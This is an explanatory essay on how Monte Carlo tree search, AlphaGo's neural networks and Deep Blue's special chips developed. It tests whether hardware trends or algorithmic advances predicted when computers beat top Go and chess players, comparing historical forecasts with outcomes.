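Here N is the number of playouts that began with the move, W is the number of those that the player to move won, t is the total number of playouts from that position, and c is a constant that the programmer chooses. The first term is the win rate. The second is a bonus that shrinks as the program tries the move more often and grows slowly as it tries other moves. The program follows the move with the highest total.

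Suppose a program has run 30 playouts on three moves, and c is 1:

| Move | Wins | Playouts | Win rate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 15 | 0.600 | 0.476 | 1.076 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 0.333 | 0.615 | 0.948 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 0.333 | 0.753 | 1.086 |

The next playout goes to C, although A has a much better record, because six trials give little information about C. If C loses that playout, it falls to 2 wins from 7 and its total drops to 0.986. A then has the highest total, 1.078, and gets the next playout. If C wins, its total rises to 1.129 and the program tries it again. A smaller value of c makes the program explore less. With c at 0.5, the program would have given the first of these playouts to A.

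The program applies the same rule to the opponent's replies, counting wins from the opponent's side, which corrects the bias from random play. Suppose the opponent has two replies to move C. The program wins 10% of playouts after the good reply and 70% after the bad one. It first tries both equally often, so C appears to win 40% of the time. As results come in, the program gives more playouts to the good reply. Once that reply has received 95% of all the playouts, C's average has fallen to 13%, close to the 10% that minimax would give. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT converges on the best move with enough playouts.

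Coulom tested two ways of valuing a position on 1,500 positions from games that his program had played against itself. One averaged the results of the playouts, and the other took the value of the best move, as minimax does. After 128 playouts, the average was typically wrong by 6.4 points of the final score and the best move's value by 41.7, because the move with the highest value after a few playouts is often just the luckiest one. After 262,144 playouts, the best move's value was slightly more accurate, with an error of 1.5 points compared with 1.9 for the average. He therefore used a formula that started close to the average and moved towards the best move's value as the number of playouts grew.

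### Crazy Stone and MoGo

Bernd Brügmann wrote the first Monte Carlo Go program in 1993, but Coulom recalls in *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go* that other programmers did not take it seriously. A group in Paris took up the method in about 2000. In 2006 Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, won the 9 by 9 event at the Computer Olympiad, and in 2007 MoGo, a program by Yizao Wang, Sylvain Gelly and others, won the 19 by 19 event. Supporters of the algorithmic view can argue that the 13 years between Brügmann's program and Crazy Stone were lost because programmers lacked a good way to allocate playouts. But computers also became much faster in those years, so the dates alone don't show what caused the delay.

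Crazy Stone's first results were less impressive than its tournament wins suggest. It had also won a small-board tournament on KGS against eight other programs, including GNU Go, but the tournament had only six rounds, and Coulom thought luck was probably one of the main reasons for the win. He then ran matches of 100 games on an ordinary PC. Crazy Stone beat Indigo, an earlier Monte Carlo program, in 61% of games. Against GNU Go it won only 25% with 4 minutes per game, 32% with 8 minutes and 36% with 16. GNU Go needed about 22 seconds per game, so Crazy Stone lost these matches despite using 11 to 44 times as much computing time.

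Coulom was more encouraged by the improvement from 25% to 36%, which he took as a sign that the program would benefit from faster machines. With 100 games in each match, the standard error of the difference is about 6.5 percentage points, so the improvement could be due to chance. Most of Crazy Stone's losses came from long tactical sequences, such as ladders, that GNU Go detected easily. Its wins came from a better evaluation of the whole board.

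In the same paper, Coulom wrote that searching the whole position with one tree "does not seem reasonable" for the full-size board, and suggested combining the search with higher-level tactical goals. MoGo won on the full-size board the following year. Even the method's inventor misjudged its prospects a year ahead, so a forecaster has little chance of predicting when such a method will appear.

Further improvements came quickly. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) describes a 2008 experiment in which MoGo, with 64 playouts per move, was about as strong as a weaker program called FatMan with 1,024. MoGo therefore needed a sixteenth as many playouts, although each may have taken longer.

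The tournament that Silver and colleagues ran for the AlphaGo paper compares the old and new methods on similar machines. Every program ran on a machine with the same specifications and used as many of its processors as it could. GNU Go had an Elo rating of 431, while the four MCTS programs were rated 1,148 (Fuego), 1,298 (Pachi), 1,888 (Zen) and 1,929 (Crazy Stone). Crazy Stone led GNU Go by about 1,500 points, and their KGS ranks of 6 dan and 5 kyu were ten grades apart.

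Part of that lead came from hardware, because Crazy Stone ran on 32 processors and GNU Go could use only one. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 Elo points in Go. At that rate, the extra processors would account for about 370 points, which leaves about 1,100 for better programming. Not all of those came from MCTS, because Coulom had since added tens of thousands of automatically generated patterns that predict expert moves and guide both the tree search and the playouts.

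MCTS programs also kept some consistent weaknesses, including the handling of several simultaneous fights, which Huang and Müller list in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*. When a group can survive only through one exact sequence of moves, random playouts usually miss it. With two such groups on the board, playouts rarely get both right, and the program may evaluate a won position as a losing one.

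### Networks that predict moves

Playouts and search would both improve if a program could quickly identify the moves worth trying. Strong human players can do this, and the KGS server had records of millions of their moves. In 2014 several programmers began training deep convolutional networks on such records. These are neural networks with many layers, developed mainly for recognising images, in which each layer combines local patterns from the layer before. The programmers gave the network each board position as an image and trained it to predict the expert's next move.

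By early 2015, two groups had trained neural networks to play Go. Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey, at the University of Edinburgh, trained one that predicted 44.4% of expert moves correctly, compared with 0.4% for random guessing among 250 legal moves. It won 12% of its games against Fuego. A group that included Chris Maddison, Aja Huang and David Silver, all later members of the AlphaGo team, trained a network that won 11% against the slightly stronger Pachi. These scores are better than they look, because the networks chose each move without looking ahead, while their opponents ran many thousands of playouts.

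Large companies soon joined in. Facebook built DarkForest, which also used a network to predict moves, and the Japanese company Dwango supported the program DeepZen. AlphaGo was therefore the strongest result from a line of work that several groups had started within about two years.

Several groups had the same idea at once, which counts against a version of the algorithmic view in which progress waits for a lone insight. The groups were probably responding to recent successes with deep networks in image recognition and to graphics processors that could run such networks quickly. Sutskever and Nair had already published a paper on imitating Go experts with convolutional networks in 2008, seven years before such networks could win even one game in ten against a good MCTS program.

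### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo's policy network had 13 layers. DeepMind trained it on about 29 million positions from 160,000 KGS games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan. During training, the program repeatedly took a position s, looked up the move a that the human had played, and adjusted the network's weights σ to make that move more probable:

$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a \mid s)}{\partial \sigma}$$

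The finished network predicted 57.0% of expert moves in games it had not been trained on, compared with 44.4% for Clark and Storkey's network. Small gains in accuracy made the network a much stronger player.

A network that imitates people learns to play likely moves, which aren't always winning moves. DeepMind therefore made a copy and had it play about 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the program changed the copy's weights ρ by the same kind of rule, multiplied by the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

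$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a \mid s)}{\partial \rho}\, z$$

Training made every move in a won game more probable and every move in a lost game less probable. A single game is a very noisy guide to which moves were good, but over a million games the good moves appear more often on the winning side. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without search, it also won 85% of games against the Go program Pachi, which ran 100,000 playouts per move.

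The value network gave Go programmers an evaluation function that was both quick and fairly accurate, which they had lacked since 1970. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised the games, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million games with the improved policy network and used just one position from each, which made the two errors almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. A single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as a set of playouts using the improved policy network, and took a fifteen-thousandth of the computation.

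During a game, AlphaGo combined these networks in an MCTS search. From position s it followed the move a with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Q is the move's average result so far, on a scale from −1 to 1. P is the probability that the policy network assigns to the move. N(s) is the total number of visits to all the position's moves, and N(s,a) is the number of visits to this move. DeepMind set c to 5.

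The important difference from UCT is the factor P. Under UCT, a move with no playouts has an infinite bonus, so the program must try all 250 moves in a position before concentrating on any of them. In AlphaGo, after 100 visits, an untried move with a probability of 0.2 has a bonus of 10, and one with a probability of 0.001 has 0.05. The program tries the first immediately and may never try the second. The policy network in effect reduces the branching factor from 250 to a small number of plausible moves.

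At the edge of the stored tree, AlphaGo evaluated the position in two ways and mixed the answers:

$$V = (1 - \lambda)\,v + \lambda\,z$$

Here v is the value network's estimate and z is the result of one playout. DeepMind set λ to 0.5, giving them equal weight. If the value network gives 0.4 (a 70% chance of winning) and the playout is a loss, V is −0.3. The program backs this number up the tree as in ordinary MCTS, and the noise from individual playouts averages out over many visits.

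DeepMind took the probabilities P from the original network, which imitated people, although the copy improved by self-play was the stronger player. AlphaGo played better with the original network, presumably because people consider a variety of promising moves, while the improved copy concentrates on one. But the value network worked better when trained on the improved copy's games.

### AlphaGo with and without its parts

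Silver and colleagues measured each part's contribution by removing parts and running a tournament between the resulting versions. All versions played on a single machine at five seconds per move. Those without the policy network used a simpler set of patterns to guide the search.

| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
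| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| Yes, without search | No | No | 1,517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |

The version with playouts alone is essentially an ordinary MCTS program. Its rating of 1,457 was well below Crazy Stone's 1,929, so DeepMind didn't start with an unusually good search. Adding the policy network raised the rating by 959 points, adding the value network by 620, and adding both by 1,433, or about six amateur dan. The complete program won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. When it gave its opponent four handicap stones, it still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen.

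This is strong evidence that the networks made the difference, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the hardware. The networks ran on the machine's eight graphics processors, which the version with playouts alone left idle and which Crazy Stone and Zen could not have used.

Search remained essential. The policy network alone was rated 1,517, a little above Pachi at 1,298 and far below the complete program. The playouts were easier to replace. In October, DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, a stronger version that dropped playouts, merged the two networks into one and learned entirely from games against itself.

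### Yudkowsky's reading of AlphaGo

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher who later wrote the essay against forecasts based on the brain's computing power, responded to the AlphaGo paper on Facebook on 27 January 2016, six weeks before the match with Lee Sedol. He called the result "a break of at least one decade faster than trend in computer Go". People sometimes asked him what would be a sign that little time remained before human-level AI, and he wrote that this was one, unlike Deep Blue's victory or robotic cars.

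He based his argument on how people play Go. Chess-style search fails at the game, and human masters rely heavily on intuition, which he attributed to a general learning ability in the human cortex. If a neural network could learn something similar, he argued, human intelligence might be less complicated than it appeared, and existing algorithms might already include some of its foundations. He also took AlphaGo as a counterexample to the claim that progress always follows a smooth exponential trend and that new algorithms never cause sudden jumps.

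Yudkowsky credited the observation about the decade to the AlphaGo paper, but Silver and colleagues instead wrote that people had previously thought such a win was at least a decade away. That describes what people expected, and a trend in measured strength could have pointed to an earlier date. Grace found that the program Zen gained close to one dan a year on KGS between 2009 and 2013. On the AlphaGo paper's rating scale, the single-machine version of AlphaGo was about 960 points, or roughly four dan, stronger than Crazy Stone. By that measure, AlphaGo was about four years ahead of the trend, which is still a large jump for a single program.

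The comparison of versions also weakens the argument about intuition. The policy network is the closest thing in AlphaGo to a master's sense of where to play, and without search it reached only amateur strength. AlphaGo needed both its trained networks and a large search to beat professionals.

### Flat stretches and jumps

If algorithms determine when machines reach a given level of play, playing strength should stay roughly flat for long periods while hardware improves, then jump when someone finds a new method. A forecaster who extends the trend in computing power would predict progress too early during the flat periods and too late at the jumps.

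The years from 2000 to 2006 and AlphaGo both fit this description reasonably well, but the longer record fits it less well. Grace concluded that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, which makes long periods without progress unlikely. Her estimates for the early years came partly from David Fotland, a leading Go programmer, who warned that the data were poor because few programs had played in human tournaments.

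The Ing challenge provides firmer evidence for part of that period. Until 2000, the winner of a yearly computer tournament played young human experts and earned larger prizes for winning with smaller handicaps. The smallest handicap with which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but in another period it didn't change for three years. Some of this unevenness is due to the rules, which recorded progress only in steps of two stones. Over the whole period, the gain averaged slightly less than one stone a year. All of it came before MCTS, so programmers were making steady progress by improving hand-written programs. This supports the idea that software mattered, but not the prediction of a long wait followed by a jump.

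MCTS also arrived gradually. Crazy Stone lost to GNU Go in 2006 despite using far more computing time, and MCTS programs took years more work to build their lead. The new method mainly let programs benefit from faster processors again, since a UCT search is easy to divide among many processors. A forecaster who noticed this in 2007 could have resumed extrapolating the hardware trend with some success, at least until 2015.

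Thompson and colleagues found that differences in computing power explain 88% of the variation in playing strength among chess programs but only 49% among Go programs. This seems to suggest that algorithms matter more in Go, but the unexplained half also includes errors in the ratings, which the researchers inferred from ranks and handicaps. In both games, a typical program was a little over five years ahead of the fitted line or behind it, so the lower percentage doesn't show that dates are harder to predict in Go. A typical Go program was about 400 points from the line and a typical chess program about 180, but the Go line rose by about 74 points a year, compared with 34 in chess, because the computing power used by Go programs doubled roughly every year.

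## Did Deep Blue win when hardware trends said it would?

The earliest forecasts about computer chess weren't based on hardware. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, told a meeting of operations researchers that a computer would be world champion within ten years. The paper he and Allen Newell published from the address in 1958 was about heuristics, rules of thumb for picking out the options worth considering, and didn't specify how fast a machine would need to be. According to *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995), computers played like beginners until 1966, when a program by Richard Greenblatt reached the level of a weak amateur.

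Chess players had mixed success with their forecasts. David Levy won his 1968 bet by beating the program Chess 4.7 in 1978, although Regan notes that the program won one game, the first a computer had taken from a master. At a press conference in January 1988, Kasparov answered "No way" when asked whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. Ten months later the grandmaster Bent Larsen lost to Deep Thought, a machine built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), written by the machine's designers, recounts these events and predicts that Deep Thought's successor would beat the world champion, "perhaps as soon as 1992".

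In 1990, Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery predicted that a computer would be world champion within four years, the computer magazine Compute! (1990) reported. The same year, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted a win by 1998. He had noticed that chess machines were gaining about 45 rating points a year on the best human players.

| Made in | Forecaster | Prediction | Basis | Outcome |
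|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | World champion by 1967 | Heuristic programming | 30 years too early |
| 1968 | Levy | No program beats him by 1978 | Judgement of the field | Correct |
| 1988 | Kasparov | No grandmaster loses before 2000 | Judgement of the machines | Wrong within a year |
| 1990 | Adams | World champion within four years | Not given | Three years too early |
| 1990 | Kurzweil | World champion by 1998 | Trend in ratings | Correct |
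| 1990 | Deep Thought's designers | World champion perhaps in 1992 | Search speed | Five years too early |

Of these six forecasts, only the one by Deep Thought's designers started from the speed of a machine, and it was off by five years. Kurzweil's was the most accurate, and the ratings available in 1990 support his method. A program passed 2000 in 1979, another passed 2200 in 1983, and Deep Thought had reached 2552 by 1990, a gain of about 50 points a year. Deep Thought's designers put the machine roughly 350 points behind Kasparov, a gap that would take seven years to close at that rate, until 1997.

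By this measure Deep Blue was almost exactly on trend. But a trend in ratings reflects every cause of improvement, including faster machines, better programs and larger budgets, so Kurzweil's success doesn't show that hardware determined the date. The designers' forecast is a better test of that claim because it includes an estimate of how much a given increase in speed would improve play.

### Belle and the value of an extra ply

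The designers' estimate came from experiments with Belle, a chess machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories. (Ken Thompson is not the Thompson of the 2022 study of computing power.) Belle ran a brute-force search on special circuits. Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* gives its speed as 160,000 positions per second by 1980 and its cost as $17,000. IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become* reports that Belle searched about eight plies deep and in 1983 became the first computer to earn the title of master.

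Ken Thompson measured the value of deeper search by having Belle play copies of itself that differed only in search depth. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) lists the results. In the 1982 experiment, which covered depths of 3 to 8 plies, each extra ply added an average of 246 rating points over 100 games. In the 1983 experiment, which covered 4 to 9 plies, the average was 217 points over 300 games.

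Deep Thought's designers rounded this to 200 points per ply. Searching one more ply takes about six times the speed, so the gain from a tenfold increase in speed is

$$\frac{200}{\log_{10} 6} \approx 257 \text{ points}$$

Hsu and colleagues also describe the gain as close to 100 points for each doubling of speed, which would be 332 points per tenfold increase. A rule of 200 points per tenfold increase is more cautious than either. It roughly fits the results of Chess 4.5, a leading program of the 1970s, which gained somewhat more than 200 points when it ran on a supercomputer ten times as fast as its usual machine. These rules differ only slightly over one doubling, but they differ by hundreds of points over the increase in speed that Deep Blue needed.

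Belle's gains from deeper search shrank considerably beyond 8 plies. Anyone who extended that flatter part of the curve would have expected a long wait for a computer world champion. Deep Thought's designers discounted this evidence because Deep Thought and Hitech, another Carnegie Mellon machine, played well above the level that Belle's curve predicted for their speed.

Hsu and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the newer machines were designed for higher speeds, they searched more selectively, and deep searches may need a different kind of chess knowledge in the evaluation function. All three are differences in design, so the line relating speed to rating may have stayed straight from one machine to the next partly because the programming kept improving.

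The Belle experiments, with only 20 games per match, were also too small to show whether the gains were shrinking. In several experiments of this kind, the deeper-searching copy usually scored between 70% and 80%. A score of 15 out of 20 corresponds to a lead of 191 rating points, but with a 95% range of about 40 to 480. Heinz found that none of the published experiments reliably measured the gain per ply, and estimated that detecting a decline would take at least 1,000 games per match.

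Heinz then ran a much larger experiment in which two copies of Fritz 6, a commercial program, played each other at different search depths. Over 17,150 games at depths of 5 to 12 plies, the copy that searched deeper won less often and drew more often as both depths increased, while its share of losses stayed about the same. This showed diminishing returns for Fritz with 95% confidence. Heinz published the result three years after Deep Blue's win, so the Deep Blue team had planned the machine without good evidence on whether the gains from deeper search would continue.

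Ken Thompson recalled in 2005 that his rough calculations in the early 1980s had suggested a machine would reach world-championship strength by searching 12 or 13 plies deep. Deep Blue's basic search reached about 12. The forecast would be impressive if he had published it at the time, but he was recalling it eight years after the match.

### From 700,000 to 200 million positions per second

In 1990 Deep Thought searched 750,000 positions per second. Its designers forecast that a successor searching a billion per second would be rated 3400, about 800 points above Deep Thought and 500 above Kasparov's best rating. Pierre Nolot, a French commentator, found it odd that they claimed only that the machine would mount a "serious challenge" to the world champion. At 3400 it would win a 25-game match by about 24–1. Alliot (1990) relayed Nolot's comment to an online chess group in *Feng's (Deep Thought)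 article in Scientific American (long)*. Feng-hsiung Hsu, the machine's chief designer, replied there that the number came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that the team had reservations about it.

By 1995 the team had a more careful calculation. Kasparov had easily beaten an experimental version of Deep Thought in a two-game match in October 1989. Hsu and colleagues put his advantage at about 350 rating points, and added another 200 because he had studied all the machine's games beforehand. Closing a gap of 550 points at 200 points per ply takes about 3 plies, and so a speed of

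$$700{,}000 \times 6^{3} \approx 150 \text{ million positions per second}$$

Deep Blue searched 200 million positions per second in 1997, a little more than this. In that sense, it won when the extrapolation implied it could. The calculation can also predict the score, by estimating how many points the increase from 700,000 to 200 million positions per second should have added. This is 286 times the speed, or about 3.2 plies.

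| Assumed gain | Points added | Predicted lead over Kasparov | Predicted lead if preparation is worth 200 points to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 per tenfold increase | 491 | 141 | −59 |
| 200 per ply | 631 | 281 | 81 |
| 100 per doubling | 816 | 466 | 266 |

The match score implies a lead of 58 points for Deep Blue, with a 95% range of −160 to 350. The team's own assumptions, 200 points per ply and 200 for preparation, predict a lead of 81 points, which is close to 58. But five of the six predictions in the table fall inside the 95% range, so the match result provides little evidence about which rule was right.

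The allowance for preparation makes the close agreement less impressive. The team guessed that studying Deep Thought's games gave Kasparov a 200-point advantage. In 1997 he had less to study, because the new version of Deep Blue had played no public games before the match. If preparation gave him no advantage, Deep Blue's predicted lead is 281 points, more than 200 above the result. The correct allowance was probably between 0 and 200 points, so the estimate of 200 points per ply looks somewhat too optimistic.

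Deep Thought 2, an intermediate machine that the team completed in 1991, also suggests a smaller gain. It searched 3 to 5 million positions per second and played about 200 points below Kasparov. It was roughly six times as fast as Deep Thought and 150 points closer to Kasparov. That is about 200 points per tenfold increase in speed, even though Deep Thought 2 also had new software and more chess knowledge. The comparison is rough because the team only approximates each machine's gap to Kasparov.

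The team's estimates of the speed needed to match Kasparov varied widely. In 1995 it thought eight of its new chips, with a raw speed of 24 to 40 million positions per second, might equal an unprepared Kasparov once the software was optimised. Yet it still planned a final machine with 1,024 chips and an effective speed of about a billion positions per second. An observer could therefore have cited the designers in support of any threshold between these speeds.

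### How IBM reached the required speed

The extrapolation gives a speed, and a forecaster needs a second trend to turn it into a date. Deep Thought reached 700,000 positions per second in August 1988. To reach 150 million, a machine had to become 214 times as fast, or double in speed 7.7 times. Moravec had found that the computing power a given sum would buy doubled every 12 to 24 months.

| Doubling time | Year the speed is available at Deep Thought's budget |
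|---|---|
| 12 months | 1996 |
| 18 months | 2000 |
| 24 months | 2004 |

A forecaster in 1990 would probably have used a doubling time of 18 months, Moravec's rate for the 1980s, and so predicted 2000. Deep Thought had started with about $5,000 in seed money, so this forecast is for a fairly cheap special-purpose machine. IBM reached the speed sooner by using far more chips. Deep Thought had two chess processors, each able to search about 500,000 positions per second on its own. The 1997 Deep Blue had 480 chips, each searching 2 to 2.5 million. Each chip was four or five times as fast, and there were 240 times as many. The machine ran at about a fifth of its theoretical peak, partly because it is hard to keep so many chips usefully busy.

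Most of the increase in speed therefore came from IBM's decision to build a large machine. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) says that with enough money the team could have built a machine more than a hundred times faster without improving the chips, because IBM's largest supercomputer of the same type had over 4,000 processors and Deep Blue used 30.

In 1990 Deep Blue's designers planned to combine 1,000 chips, each searching at least 3 million positions per second, and to play a first game in 1992. Designing the new chip then took more than three years, and the machine that beat Kasparov had fewer than half the planned chips and a fifth of the planned speed. It was ready about five years later than planned, mainly because the team misjudged its own engineering schedule.

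### Search and chess knowledge in Deep Blue

Deep Blue ran on 30 IBM processors, each controlling 16 chess chips. In a 12-ply search, one processor searched the first four plies in software, all 30 shared the next four, and the chips searched the last four. Every four plies multiply the number of positions by about a thousand, so the chips handled more than 99% of the positions. Software controlled the first eight plies, and the programmers could make that part of the search as selective as they liked without slowing the machine down.

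The programmers used that freedom to search important lines more deeply. One of their methods, singular extensions, searches further whenever a player has only one good reply. For example, a player with a trapped piece may have fewer and fewer ways to save it, and the program follows the line until the piece is lost or escapes. In the 1997 match these extensions took the search to about 40 plies in forcing lines, compared with about 12 elsewhere.

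At the end of each line, the chips ran a quiescence search, which follows captures and some checks until the position is stable. Without it, a program might stop just after capturing a knight and count the knight as won, even though its opponent can recapture. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that searched four plies deeper. Searching those four plies would take up to a thousand times as much computing, while quiescence search usually examines only two to four times as many positions. Successful programs had used the method since the 1970s. A curve relating speed to rating for such programs already includes the benefit of this and other software improvements.

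Better chip technology also made room for more chess knowledge. Deep Thought's two processors were part of a board of 250 chips, and each move generator, the part that finds legal moves, had about 36,000 transistors. The 1997 chip had 1.5 million transistors and was a complete chess machine. In the 1995 version, the evaluation function, which assessed features such as pinned pieces, pawn structure and king safety, took up two-thirds of the chip. Before a player castled, for instance, the 1997 chip made three estimates of the king's safety, one for castling on each side and one for staying in the centre, and weighted them by how easy castling would be.

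It is hard to divide the credit for Deep Blue's win between hardware and software. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do the chip's work on one position. In 1995 the team had estimated only 2,000 to 3,000 for the earlier version. At 200 million positions per second, these estimates put Deep Blue anywhere from 400,000 to 8 million MIPS. Moravec's inference that Kasparov used 1/30 of his brainpower depends on a figure of 16,000 instructions per position.

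A test from early 1997 shows how much the extra knowledge helped. Because of a hardware fault, a single chip ran at 7% to 14% of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial program on a personal computer. It beat two leading commercial programs in all ten games. Hsu calculated with about 95% confidence that it was at least 200 rating points stronger in games between machines. He warned that the result didn't measure strength against people, since the chip repeatedly exploited a few serious weaknesses in its opponents.

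Search speed can't explain those ten wins, but hardware still helped. A personal computer would have needed to run 6 to 14 billion instructions per second to do the same work, at 40,000 instructions per position and 140,000 to 350,000 positions per second. Moravec estimated that a typical one ran at a little over 100 million. The commercial programs couldn't have used Deep Blue's evaluation function without searching far fewer positions. Deep Blue's special circuits evaluated positions quickly enough for the team to include all this knowledge and still search deeply.

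### What changed between the two matches

Kasparov and Deep Blue were level after four games of their 1996 match. Kasparov then won the last two easily after finding the machine's weaknesses, and Hsu concluded that computing speed alone wasn't enough. Levy's 1984 match against Cray Blitz, a program running on a Cray supercomputer, was an earlier example. He won 4–0 although the two were about equally strong. In the slides for a talk, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu described Deep Thought as a tournament grandmaster but not a match grandmaster. It met each tournament opponent only once, but a strong player could find a weakness during a match and use it again.

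For the rematch, the team prioritized chess knowledge over speed. It revised the chip to include as many features of a position as possible and made each feature's weight adjustable from software, so the programmers could correct a weakness overnight. They did change weights between games. The revised chip could also detect repeated positions and generate attacking moves, which helped it discard irrelevant lines. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin suggested improvements to the evaluation function. Hsu says that more work on the software could have made the machine two to four times faster, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge.

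Deep Blue's score against Kasparov rose from 2 out of 6 in 1996 to 3.5 out of 6 in 1997. These scores correspond to playing 120 Elo points below him and then 58 above, a gain of 178. For speed alone to explain this gain, the machine would have needed to become about five times faster if each extra ply of search adds 200 points, or nearly eight times faster if each tenfold speedup adds 200 points. But the two matches had only twelve games in total, and Kasparov resigned one in a drawn position, so the real gain could have been much smaller.

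The team had somewhat better evidence of strength from Deep Blue Jr., a smaller version that ran on a single workstation. It scored better than three to one against the grandmasters who worked on the project, whose average rating was in the high 2500s. Hsu inferred a rating above 2700, enough for the world's top ten. These private games were against people who knew the machine well, so they are useful evidence that the gaps in its chess knowledge were no longer easy to exploit. They also suggest that a fraction of Deep Blue's hardware could play at close to world-championship level.

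### Special machines and desktop computers

The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated programs since the 1980s by playing them against each other on standard hardware. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, looked for sudden jumps in the top rating on the association's list between 1984 and 2018. It measured each jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the previous rate of progress. It found no jump of ten years or more, and the most notable was one of four years in 2008.

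Even that jump had two causes, because the association introduced faster computers at the same time as a new version of the program Rybka reached the top of the list. The average program gained about 120 points when the hardware changed, but Rybka also produced a large jump on two other rating lists that kept their old hardware. A smooth rating trend can therefore come from hardware and software improvements that happen at different times, or occasionally together.

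These results are sometimes relevant to the claim that Deep Blue was on trend, but they can't confirm it. The association rates programs on ordinary computers, so its list excludes Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chips. The list shows desktop programs improving steadily and passing the best human player much later than Deep Blue did. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), this happened in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 and Kasparov, still the highest-rated person, was rated 2851.

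The year 2006 is approximate too. The association calculates its ratings from games between programs, and Hsu's tests show how far such games can exaggerate differences in strength. A lead of 51 points over Kasparov could easily disappear if the two scales don't match exactly. The date also depends on the association's choice of computers. Until 2008 it used machines with a 1,200 MHz processor, which could execute at most a few billion instructions per second. Hsu estimated that Deep Blue executed the equivalent of about 8 trillion. Rybka needed so much less computing power largely because programmers had found better ways to use the hardware.

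In 1999 Hsu was forming a company to make a new chess chip for consumers, and wrote that it could let a desktop computer beat the world champion in a formal match as early as 2000. An 18-month doubling time gives the same date for a cheap special-purpose machine. A forecast of a win in 1998 was nearly right for a supercomputer built by IBM, but about eight years too early for a program on an ordinary desktop computer.

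## Did AlphaGo win a decade early?

Forecasts for Go varied much more than forecasts for chess. The dates people gave for a computer champion ranged from 2015 to about 2097, although most of these forecasters knew the game or its programs well. The longest estimate was a personal judgement by Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go player. In 1997, shortly after Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, he told a New York Times reporter that it might take a hundred years or longer, according to a later article that Deccan Herald republished.

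### Hsu's forecast from hardware

Ten years later Hsu made the only well-known hardware-based forecast for Go. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) he predicted that a world-champion Go machine could exist within ten years and would use brute-force search, as Deep Blue had. He acknowledged that the leading Go programmers all dismissed this method.

Hsu had to address both problems that had made chess methods fail in Go. To handle the width of the tree, he relied on null-move pruning. The program searches as if it had passed its turn, and if its position still looks good after a shallow search, it stops examining that line. Hsu estimated that using this repeatedly cuts the effective number of moves per position to about the fourth root of the real number, compared with the square root for alpha-beta search alone. With 200 legal moves, the fourth root is just under 4, while Deep Blue had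 faced an effective 6 in chess. A machine as fast as Deep Blue could therefore search 12 plies deep in Go.

Evaluation was harder. To find out whether one group of stones will survive, a program may have to search between 1,000 and 1 million positions, and a typical board has more than ten such groups that affect one another. Hsu hoped that a program could store the result of each local fight and reuse it throughout the tree, so that judging the whole board would cost no more than judging one group. At the upper end of his range, matching Deep Blue's search would then take

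$$2 \times 10^{8} \times 10^{6} = 2 \times 10^{14} \text{ positions per second}$$

He reached roughly this speed by multiplying three factors of 100. A single modern chip could be 100 times as fast as all of Deep Blue, 480 such chips working together would be another 100 times as fast, and ten more years of progress in chip technology would add a third factor of 100.

Only the third factor required waiting. By the same arithmetic, a machine with 480 chips and 2007 technology would have searched about 2 trillion positions per second, and Hsu's "gut feeling" was that 1 trillion would be enough. His figures are therefore consistent with any date between 2007 and 2017, and the ten years must have included time to solve the software problems.

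AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 19 months before Hsu's deadline, but it used a different method from the one Hsu had expected. He thought a Go champion would need to examine up to a million times more positions than Deep Blue. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer and used trained neural networks to judge them. Hsu's date was close, but the win doesn't support the calculation behind it.

### Forecasts from trends and from judgement

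Other forecasters extended the trend in the programs' playing strength. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, projected that programs would overtake the best humans in four years, according to *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that programs were gaining about one dan a year and at this rate might beat the world champion in about a decade. Sutton also extended a trend in strength in his slides, and arrived at 2025.

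These forecasts are up to ten years apart, probably because nobody knew how much the programs still had to improve. Zen, one of the strongest programs, was ranked 5 dan on the KGS server in 2011 and 6 dan in 2012. At one dan a year, a program would rise from 5 dan to 9 dan, the top of the server's scale, in Yamashita's four years, and from 6 dan to the equivalent of 16 dan in Bostrom's ten.

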